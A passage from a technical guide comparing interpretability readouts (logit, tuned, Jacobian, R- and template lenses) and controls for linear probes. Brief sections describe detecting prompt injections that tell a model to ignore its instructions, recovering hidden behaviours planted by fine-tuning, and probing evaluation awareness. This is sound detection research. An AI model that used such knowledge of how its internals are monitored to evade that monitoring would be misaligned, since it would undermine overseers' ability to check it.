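where the weights $w_v$ are the model's original output probabilities, so that thousands of rare tokens do not dominate the result. A value of 1 means that lens and model changed in the same way, and 0 means that the changes were unrelated.

In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Some of the rise is expected, because fewer layers remain between the intervention and the output.

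A lens can pass both tests without revealing anything about the model's intermediate steps. A readout that exactly reproduced the effect of all remaining layers would pass perfectly, because every intervention would change its output just as it changes the model's, yet it would show only the final answer at every layer. Passing the tests therefore shows that the lens responds to information that drives the output, but not that the words it returns describe what the state holds.

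### Reporting the state or forecasting the output

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its map may perform computation that the model performs only in later layers. Barez and colleagues warn that aligning intermediate states with the final prediction can obscure the steps between the two.

A tuned lens can return an answer at a layer where the model has not yet combined the facts behind it, because an affine map can combine them by addition. Suppose that the state at "is" in the Marseille prompt separately encodes that the country is France and that the answer should be a capital. The map could learn to add 2 to the scores of "Paris", "French" and "Europe" for the France direction, and 2 to the scores of "Paris", "Beijing" and "Rome" for the capital direction. "Paris" would then score 4 and the other tokens 2. If these five tokens were the whole vocabulary, "Paris" would have a probability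 of 65%.

A tuned lens trained against the model's own final distribution can still learn to predict what later layers will compute. This target keeps the lens from learning anything the model never computes, but it includes everything that the later layers compute. For each state, the best possible lens under this objective would forecast the model's output by returning the average of the model's final predictions over all contexts that lead to that state.

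In early layers, where the state holds little information about the output, a tuned lens's prediction can come mostly from its constant term. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing the constant made its readings nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its improvement over the logit lens at these depths therefore came almost entirely from a fixed correction that did not depend on the prompt. Running a lens with and without its constant quickly shows whether an early reading reflects the text at all. Even so, the tuned lens was the best of three lenses at predicting that model's output at every depth.

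The objection has limits, because a tuned lens does not always repeat the final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models classification tasks with incorrect worked examples in the prompt. For most models and tasks, the tuned lens at some middle layer classified more accurately than the model's final output, which the incorrect examples had made less accurate. A lens that only anticipated the output would have made the same mistakes. A plausible reason is that ordinary training text contains few such prompts, so the map could not learn what the later layers do with them.

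*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes for which the correct next-token probabilities are known. Readings from middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's output was. The late layers may have made a good prediction worse, or the difference may come from the averaging, since an average over many contexts can be more accurate than the individual predictions.

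The lens's scores can also contain information that a list of its top tokens would not show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a certain object was in an image. They recorded only two tuned-lens scores per layer, which in practice were those for "yes" and "no". Probes trained on these scores across all layers recovered much of the information about the image, including details the question had not mentioned. The map therefore keeps some information that is irrelevant to the answer, but extracting it requires training another classifier.

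### Questions for which forecasting does no harm

A forecast is appropriate when the question is about the model's output. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, in which text inserted into a prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions. They recorded the lens's probability for each answer option at every layer of Pythia 12B and trained an outlier detector on normal prompts only. The detector separated normal from manipulated prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and it did better with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on most tasks. However, a standard outlier test on the raw states of the middle layer was about as good overall, so detection did not require the lens.

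Tuned lenses can also be used to estimate how difficult an input is from its prediction depth, the layer after which the top token stops changing. Examples that Pythia 12B learned late in training tended to have a greater prediction depth. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used tuned lenses to test whether Llama-3-8B and four other models settle later on wrong answers. The correlation was positive in 97% of the comparisons but below 0.3 in 80%, so prediction depth is a poor guide to whether any single answer is wrong.

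Such depths mark the layer from which an affine map can predict the final token, which may be earlier than the layer at which the model itself combines the relevant information. They can be used to compare inputs, but not to claim that a model "decided" at layer 20.

### Tuned and plain lenses on newer models

For some purposes, training a tuned lens brings no benefit. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using features such as the entropy of the lens's distribution and the rank of the chosen token at each layer. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the logit lens scored 0.790 and the tuned lens 0.782 for Llama 3 8B, while for Llama 2 13B they scored 0.847 and 0.846. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the logit lens was slightly ahead for all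 three Llama models. The reason may be that a classifier can learn to correct for a distortion that is the same on every prompt, which a person reading the top tokens cannot do as easily.

The results differ more when researchers use the reading to guide an intervention. Billa studied steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream to push a model towards a chosen answer. Billa computed each vector as the average state on prompts with that answer minus the average state on the others. For five types of task in Gemma-2-2B, Billa found the layer at which each lens most often gave the right answer, steered at that layer, and compared the effect with that of steering at the best of the model's 26 layers.

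| Task | Share of the best effect, layer chosen by logit lens | Share of the best effect, layer chosen by tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences | 100% | 47% |
| Word transformations | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The logit lens identified a layer at or near the best one for steering on four of the five tasks, while the tuned lens did so on only one. According to Billa, steering works when the added vector already points along the answer's direction in the unembedding, which is what the logit lens measures. The tuned lens detects answers two to five layers earlier, while they are still represented in other coordinates, and adding the vector at those layers often had little effect. The logit lens failed only on geography, where it selected the last layer, the layer at which its readings in this study were least reliable.

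Billa recommends the logit lens for choosing where to steer and the tuned lens for finding when a concept first emerges. The steering recommendation is based on one small model and one way of building the steering vector. The tuned lens reliably shows when a concept emerges only if the concept is the answer itself.

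## Using the Jacobian lens to read intermediate concepts

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it is poorly suited to finding the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, averages over many contexts how small changes to a hidden state affect the model's later output, and it has no training target.

### From a derivative to a readout

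The slope of a function of one variable is the change in its output per unit change in its input. The Jacobian is a matrix that extends this to functions that turn one vector into another. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output coordinate $i$ per unit change in input coordinate $j$.

In the toy model from the earlier sections, the later layers rotate every state by 90 degrees, so their Jacobian is the same rotation matrix that the tuned lens learned. If the later layers also add (0, 2) to every state, the Jacobian stays the same, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The Jacobian lens therefore corrects for rotated coordinates but not for a constant shift, which the tuned lens corrects for with its vector $b_\ell$.

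In a language model, a change to the state at position $t$ also reaches later positions through the token-mixing parts of the layers. Its effect on the final state at position $t'$ has its own Jacobian, which differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts, over source positions $t$, and over all target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

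The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The averaging is meant to separate a concept's general tendency to make a word more likely from its effects in a particular prompt. For example, the concept of France might lead to "Paris" in one text and "wine" in another, but across many texts it also makes the word "France" more likely.

The standard fit uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles pretraining data. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method, describes the computation as one backward pass for each coordinate of the final state. Pass $i$ produces row $i$ of the matrix for every earlier layer. With a stream of width 4096, the full fit needs about four million backward passes, although they can run in batches. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting on 100 prompts took about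 11 GPU-hours on an A40 for a 9-billion-parameter model, and estimates 110 GPU-hours for the full thousand. A smaller fit is a sensible start, since ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The published code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them as the formula does, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026). Adding them up gives every pair of positions equal weight and otherwise only scales the matrix, which the normalization undoes. The code also departs from the formula by skipping the first 16 positions of each text, because they attract attention regardless of their content and have unusual statistics. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens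 to the readings.

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ give one direction per token at each layer, and a researcher can use these directions to intervene as well as to read. To exchange two concepts, such as France and China, let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are their directions, and let $V^+$ be its pseudoinverse. Then

$$c = V^+ h_\ell, \qquad h_\ell' = h_\ell + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big),$$

where swap exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions are rarely at right angles, and measuring each one separately would count their overlap twice. In a model with RMSNorm, the weights $\gamma$ should first be multiplied into the unembedding. Otherwise the intervention changes a slightly different direction from the one that produced the reading.

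### When a derivative skips ahead and when it does not

A small example shows why the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can disagree. Suppose a state has one coordinate for France and one for Paris. The France coordinate $x$ is 2 when the text concerns France and 0 otherwise, and the Paris coordinate is still 0 in both cases. A later layer leaves $x$ unchanged and writes 3 into the Paris coordinate whenever $x$ exceeds 1.

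A perfectly trained tuned lens learns to compute the Paris coordinate as $1.5x$, which is correct for both values of $x$. At $x = 2$ it gives (France 2, Paris 3) and reads "Paris". The Jacobian lens depends on the effect of a tiny change in $x$. Moving $x$ from 2 to 2.01 leaves the Paris coordinate at 3, so the derivative of this step is zero, as it is at $x = 0$. At $x = 2$ the Jacobian lens therefore gives (France 2, Paris 0) and reads "France". The logit lens would also read "France" here, because both coordinates keep their meaning through the later layers. If those layers also rotated the state, the logit lens could fail while the Jacobian lens would still read "France".

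The France coordinate causes the model to output "Paris", and setting $x$ to 0 would remove the 3. The derivative is zero only because the step has saturated, so a tiny change in $x$ has no effect. If the later layer also erases the France coordinate, the final state is (0, 3) and no tiny change in $x$ alters it. The lens then returns no particular word, even though the intermediate state contains France and the model uses it. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a concept.

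The example also depends on $x$ being clearly on one side of the step. If the step were smooth and $x$ took every value between 0 and 2 equally often, the average slope would be the total rise divided by the distance, which is 1.5, and the Jacobian lens would also give "Paris". More generally, Stein's lemma implies that when states have a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative equals the coefficients of a linear regression. Gurnee and colleagues use the lemma to motivate a related lens and note that real activations are not Gaussian. How far the Jacobian lens avoids skipping ahead therefore has to be measured for each model.

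Regression and the derivative also treat the rest of the context differently. Texts about France often mention Paris earlier on, and a later attention layer may copy the word from there. The regression weight on the France coordinate includes this correlation, but the derivative excludes it because it holds the other positions fixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review written at Anthropic's request, gives a similar explanation for the tuned lens's weakness: a regression predicts everything that usually accompanies a thought of basketball, including what later layers will work out from it, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that processing.

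### The three lenses on known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six groups of prompts, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, misspelled words and couplets whose rhyme the model has to plan. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept, a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens recovered the concept at cutoff $k$ if that token was among its top $k$ at any layer. The overall score combined many cutoffs, and a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

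| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the intermediate concept | Second | Last | Best in all six groups |
| Effect on the output of removing the concept's direction, two-step questions | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |
| Answers changed by swapping two concepts | Fewer | Fewer | Most, in all three Claude models tested |
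| Agreement with the model's next-token distribution | Second at most depths | Best | Worst at most depths |

The Jacobian lens was only modestly better than the logit lens on two-step questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but substantially better on the other four groups. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the evocative passages and the couplets. The readings for those two groups came from a full stop or a line break, where a forecast of the next token carries little information about the topic.

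One prompt had "Mars" as its intermediate concept and "red" as its answer. As depth increased, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards. Gurnee and colleagues chose this and five other prompts to illustrate differences between the lenses, so the scores over whole groups are better evidence than the examples.

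The causal tests are the most informative part of the comparison, because a lens could find the right word along a direction that the model never uses. The Jacobian lens has some built-in advantage in these tests, since its directions come from derivatives of the output. But those derivatives are for the word "Mars", and the test is whether a different word, the answer "red", changes.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested one version of the lens that includes only effects on the current position and another that includes only effects on later ones. They describe the results as fairly consistent across versions, but the reviewer concludes from the same experiment that lenses limited to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens and that the rest of the gain comes from future tokens. This makes sense for intermediate concepts, since "basketball" is rarely the next token after "Michael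 Jordan" but is quite likely to come up soon.

The scores may understate what the restricted version can do. According to the reviewer, Gurnee and colleagues found it visibly better than the logit lens in earlier layers. A score that accepts the right word at any layer misses this improvement if the concept is still readable in a later layer. The later outputs that matter also seem to be the nearby ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separates the average over later outputs into short-range predictions and a sparse set of concepts.

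### Why token directions reveal concepts

The lens's definition does not guarantee that a model stores an intermediate concept along a direction related to the word for it. The reviewer explains why a model would do so, using factual recall as an example. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago before it is clear which of them the text will need. Many later computations may use these facts, so storing each one along a consistent direction is efficient. Some of those computations output the corresponding word, which connects the shared direction to the output.

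The reviewer also considers a simpler explanation for the swap experiments. The unembedding direction for "Paris" might be roughly the sum of the directions for "France" and "capital city". A model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" could then produce "Paris" by adding a general association with France to one with capital cities, without ever identifying the country. Swapping France for China would change the answer only because the France direction overlaps with the Paris direction.

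Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept, such as the country, worked significantly better than swapping the answers in the same layers. If overlap fully explained the effect, the two swaps should work about equally well. In the reviewer's own replication on Qwen3.6 27B, they did so on some prompts. Overlap therefore does not explain the effect in general, but it may for particular questions.

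The reviewer expects the lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses. Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt can produce a false positive. In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the model copied a sentence unrelated to the concept, yet a mention anywhere in the prompt was enough to bring the concept to the top of the lens output on most trials. Explicitly instructing the model to think about the concept increased this effect only modestly. A word like "fake" in the lens output is therefore more informative when nothing in the prompt resembles it.

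Errors in a lens direction matter more for interventions than for readings. Removing the direction removes only the part of the concept it captures, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies whatever else the direction contains. Lens directions also capture little of the model's full state. Gurnee and colleagues approximated states with combinations of at most a few dozen lens directions, which explained no more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

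### The range of depth with coherent readings

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jacobian lens readings are coherent from roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers they look like noise. Where the coherent range starts, the scores begin to concentrate on a few tokens, and the same word begins to rank first at neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readings switch to the next token. For example, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence containing "crookedly". At the fragment "ook", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly" in the last few.

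The start of the range seems to mark a real change in the model. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and measured, without using the lens, where the resulting state lay between the two unblended states. In early layers, the state's position shifted smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the state was usually close to one country or the other. Earlier layers may still hold readable concepts, and they leave open whether the lens fails there.

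The Jacobian lens is most worth the extra computation between about 38% and 58% of depth, where it finds concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From about 62% upwards, the logit lens begins to find them too, and their readings converge. In the last few layers, the readings from all three lenses agree.

These percentages do not carry over to every model. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a 32-layer model trained from scratch on Italian and English. They estimated that the lens's useful range in this model was 61 to 94% of depth. They then gave the model 125 prompts, built from 25 facts, that each contained a falsehood such as London being the capital of France. The model answered 29 wrongly. In 25 of these cases, the Jacobian lens ranked the true answer among its top ten tokens at some layer in that range, compared with 21 for the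 plain unembedding.

In the four remaining cases, the Jacobian lens ranked the true answer 8th or 9th, and the plain unembedding ranked it 17th to 21st. With a cutoff of 25, the plain unembedding would have found those four as well. All four disagreements within the useful range favoured the Jacobian lens. Disagreements in the early layers split six to four, as one would expect from noise.

Davide and Collovà also removed the false answer's direction from the state during generation. This restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases, while removing a random direction restored none. They report the same success rate for directions from the plain unembedding, and conclude that the Jacobian helps more with reading than with intervening. This fits the Claude measurements better than it first appears to, because a range that starts at 61% of the model's depth leaves out the depths where the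 two lenses differ most. The result counts against the view of Barez and colleagues that the logit lens is largely useless for interventions.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 small and medium found no advantage for the Jacobian lens. It mainly compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. The logit lens ranked the token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with the Jacobian lens ahead by one rank at the remaining layer. In early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd throughout.

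The replication also scored both lenses on tokens one to five positions further on, which seems closer to what the Jacobian lens is for. In the small model, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens by about 8 to 9 nats at every distance. In the medium model, the gap was about 5 nats at the nearest position and about 7 at the others.

A coding error is unlikely, because setting the matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly and the computed derivatives matched the effect of small changes to the network. The fit used only 30 sequences, but repeating it with 150 barely changed the results, and ten were enough on Sonnet 4.5. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, which was still much worse than the logit lens.

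Token frequency did not explain the result either. Each token has a constant that both lenses add to its score in the final step, and these constants had a correlation of 0.66 with log token frequency. Subtracting them made both lenses much worse, but the logit lens was still better at every layer of the small model.

Recovering the next token is not a fair test of a method for reading intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens did worst of the three on that measure, so the replication is consistent with their results. Recovering tokens a few positions ahead is a better test, but in ordinary text many of them are words like "the" or "of", which no intermediate concept would predict. GPT-2 is also the model family on which the logit lens works unusually well.

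The replication is a good reason not to use the Jacobian lens to forecast a small model's output, but it leaves open whether the lens reads intermediate concepts in such models. A direct test of that would use two-step questions that the model answers correctly, though GPT-2 may be too small to answer many.

### Dependence on the fitting corpus

$J_\ell$ is averaged over particular texts, and changing those texts can change the reading of the same state. He et al. fitted one Jacobian lens for Ministral-3-8B on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then compared the lenses' top tokens at the last position of 80 prompts. The top tokens differed on 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. For lenses fitted on different samples of the same language, they differed on only 1 to 10%, so chance variation between samples cannot explain the gap. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German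 lenses also gave different readings, even though the two languages share a script.

Many of these disagreements are more about the word than the concept. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. This follows from the definition of the lens as an average over texts. A state about London makes a model more likely to output "London" in English texts and the Chinese name in Chinese texts, so the lens's output depends on which texts were averaged.

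To compare such readings, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding. This network breaks each row into a small number of reusable features, and words with similar meanings can share features even when their tokens differ. In about 60% of the cases where the English and Chinese lenses on Ministral had different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both. In the rest, the top feature differed too, so the corpus can affect more than the choice of language.

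These results weaken one conclusion from the Claude experiments. Gurnee and colleagues read English words from intermediate states on a Chinese prompt and concluded that the model was working in English. But a lens fitted mostly on English text could produce English words even if the model wasn't working in English. Their swap experiments provide separate evidence, though the reviewer suspects that overlapping directions for translated words could affect the multilingual results too.

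Nobody seems to have tested whether the fitting corpus matters as much for safety-relevant readings. He et al. propose varying how often the fitting texts discuss oversight and checking whether signs of evaluation awareness change. For now, a conclusion that depends on a particular word should be based on at least two lenses fitted on different kinds of text, with a second fit on the same kind of text as a control.

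### Concepts that take several tokens

The basic lens can show "blackmail" only as a fragment such as "black". Averaging the scores of a word's pieces did not help in the tests by Gurnee and colleagues. They instead built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that $w$ would naturally continue, without using the word itself. The direction for the word is

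$$t_w = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average state at the end of the passages for $w$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ are the mean and covariance over all passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilizes the inverse. The formula gives a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from those where it is not.

On 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, but swapping the Jacobian lens directions for the first tokens of their names did not.

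Like the tuned lens, the template lens learns from upcoming words, so it sometimes shows the answer in early layers, before the intermediate concepts. A small set of words also ranks high on many unrelated transcripts. The method needs a few hundred forward passes per word and a word list chosen in advance, so it is best suited to checking for particular concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also describe an *oracle lens*, in which a trained model proposes whole phrases, such as "expose his affair and". This lens doesn't need a fixed word list, but it requires fine-tuning two further models.

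### Variants that change the derivatives or the average

Averaging Jacobians across contexts can destroy information. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. Suppose that later layers rotate the state by 90 degrees in half of all contexts and by −90 degrees in the rest. The two rotation matrices average to zero, so the lens returns nothing even though the state determines the output in every context. The lens should therefore work best for concepts that affect the output in a similar way across contexts.

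Noise in the derivatives is a separate problem, and it can build up over many layers of backpropagation. *R-Lens* presents a version that changes the backward pass in three places:

- **Normalization.** The backward pass treats the divisor as a constant. An ordinary derivative includes the fact that a longer state also has a larger divisor, which cancels the effect of the extra length.
- **Activation functions in the MLP.** The function SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and the backward pass holds this factor fixed.
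- **Gated MLPs.** These multiply two branches together. An ordinary derivative counts the product once for each branch, so the modified pass gives each branch half.

The rules don't change the model's own computation and add almost no overhead. In five groups of tests similar to those of Gurnee and colleagues, the R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens on every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. The advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

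The two lenses differed most in early layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. This is good evidence that some of the noise in early Jacobian lens readings comes from the method rather than from a lack of readable content in those layers. It does not show that the model uses Japan as a step in its reasoning at layer 2, since the word may just be an association with sushi.

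The R-lens needs its own causal evidence because the modified derivatives no longer describe the model's true response to small changes. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens directions from all layers lowered accuracy more than removing those of the Jacobian lens or the logit lens. The same was true when the directions were removed from only the first half of the layers, except in two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The test changed the state at the second-to-last position of each prompt, so it does not validate the early reading at "sushi".

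The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, uses similar backward rules and also changes the average. It sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each one, and combines the results:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ are trained on questions with known intermediate steps, and clusters that give incoherent readings get small or negative weights. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so it cannot work in two contexts that require opposite rotations. Success on questions like those used for training would also be weak evidence of its validity, because the weights were chosen to produce that success.

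Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether the lens could reveal hidden behaviours that they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning. They extracted the main directions in which the weights had changed and decoded these into words. With the J++-lens, a word naming the behaviour appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 settings but rarely improved its rank when all layers were combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. A word that persists through many layers may therefore not be meaningful. Decoding a few unrelated directions would show whether the word appears there too.

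## Training a linear probe and controlling its result

Unlike the lenses, a linear probe can be trained to detect any property that researchers can label, including one that no single word names, such as whether the model's answer is correct. But the probe may learn something about its labelled examples that has little to do with the model.

### Fitting a probe at each layer

For a label with several possible values, the probe computes

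$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $W$ has one row per value. For a numerical label, such as a count, $W$ has a single row and there is no softmax. The procedure is:

1. Choose a property and collect texts with known labels.
2. Run the model on the texts and save $h_\ell$ at every layer and at each token position of interest.
3. Divide the texts into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-duplicates in the same set.
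4. For every layer and position, fit a regularized linear classifier or regression on the training set.
5. Plot accuracy on held-out texts against depth.

A probe's accuracy depends on how common each label is. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained probes on BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. The probe for named entities reached 93.5%, only 7.4 points more than the 86.1% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. The probe for grammatical relations reached 76.0%, which is 64.6 points above the equivalent baseline of 11.4%.

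A probe for whether a model's answer is correct can serve as a forecast if it reads the hidden state at the last token of the question. If it reads the state after the answer, that state also contains the answer, and the probe may just learn which answers tend to be wrong.

If the texts were generated from a template, a random split puts almost identical sentences in the training and test sets, so the test measures memorization. The same happens with single words, because a probe trained on "table" as a noun can label it correctly in any new sentence. Splitting by template, word or source document prevents this.

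**Regularization.** *Model Internal Sleuthing* uses ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution:

$$W^\top = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the training states, $Y$ contains the labels, coded as zeros and ones, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a probe with more dimensions than examples can usually fit any labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used 784 items and states of width 2,048, so it reduced the states to their 16 main directions of variation before fitting. This limits overfitting, but it also discards any property stored along a direction in which the states vary little. Outlier dimensions can also take up some of the 16 directions.

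When probes are trained at dozens of layers and several positions, the best test score will be somewhat too high by chance. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* by splitting their data 60/20/20, choosing the layer on the validation set, and using the test set once. The way scores change across layers can also mislead. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovers the input token's identity most easily in the earliest layers. A property correlated with particular words will therefore seem to appear early, and a later decline may only mean that word identity has become harder to read.

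### Shuffled labels and surface features

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and fit the probe again. Held-out accuracy should fall to chance, and if it does not, information is leaking between the sets. Passing this test says little about what the probe reads. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which used probes to classify texts by emotion, shows how different the usual baselines can be:

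| Classifier | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance, ten emotions | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word frequencies in the text, no model | 54.6% |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores 53 points higher than the shuffled probe but only 9 points higher than a classifier given the words alone. Most of its accuracy could therefore come from information about the words that the model has simply carried forward from its input.

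Word-based classifiers predict some properties better than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), one reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for toxicity but only 0.83 for sentiment, where a method that used internal states reached 0.97. The gap for sentiment is probably because phrases such as "not bad" require combining words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common label and the best text-only classifier. This is a sensible minimum, but failing it doesn't rule out that the probe is reading something the model computed.

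### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can be by memorizing a label for each word. They probed ELMo, a recurrent model, for parts of speech. Their control task randomly assigns each word one of the 45 tags and keeps that tag in all contexts, so "table" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can therefore score well on new sentences, but only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. If the labels were shuffled separately for each example, there would be no fixed link between words and tags to learn.

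Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe, it was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units was not meaningfully more accurate on the real task, but it memorized far more.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
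| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The subtraction shows how much the linear probe could have memorized. Memorization did not necessarily produce 71.2 points of the probe's accuracy on the real task, since the probe may solve the two tasks in different ways. Hewitt and Liang found that small hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights could all raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular method, did not reliably raise it.

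Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control accuracy does not depend on the probe alone, because the states themselves may encode the control labels. The ELMo results support this, since the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task in one layer and about 65% in the other, a difference that must come from the states. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the states, so a low value is a reason to suspect memorization but does not measure the probe's capacity.

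The control also has to test for the shortcut the probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a state from a written-out solution would help the model when inserted into a run without one. States from earlier in the solution helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the ROC measure.

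For numerical labels, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed models for geography, replaces the subtraction with a ratio:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}.$$

If a probe misplaces cities by 500 km on average and its shuffled version misplaces them by 2,000 km, the error reduction is 0.75. The paper averages the shuffled error over ten repetitions, which is worth copying because a single shuffle can give an unusually high or low error by chance.

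### Untrained models and new distributions

A network with random weights mixes its input in ways a linear probe can use. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the accuracy comes from the input and the architecture alone. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which trained and random networks differed most clearly when the probe had few training examples. With plenty of data, a probe can extract a lot of information from a random network.

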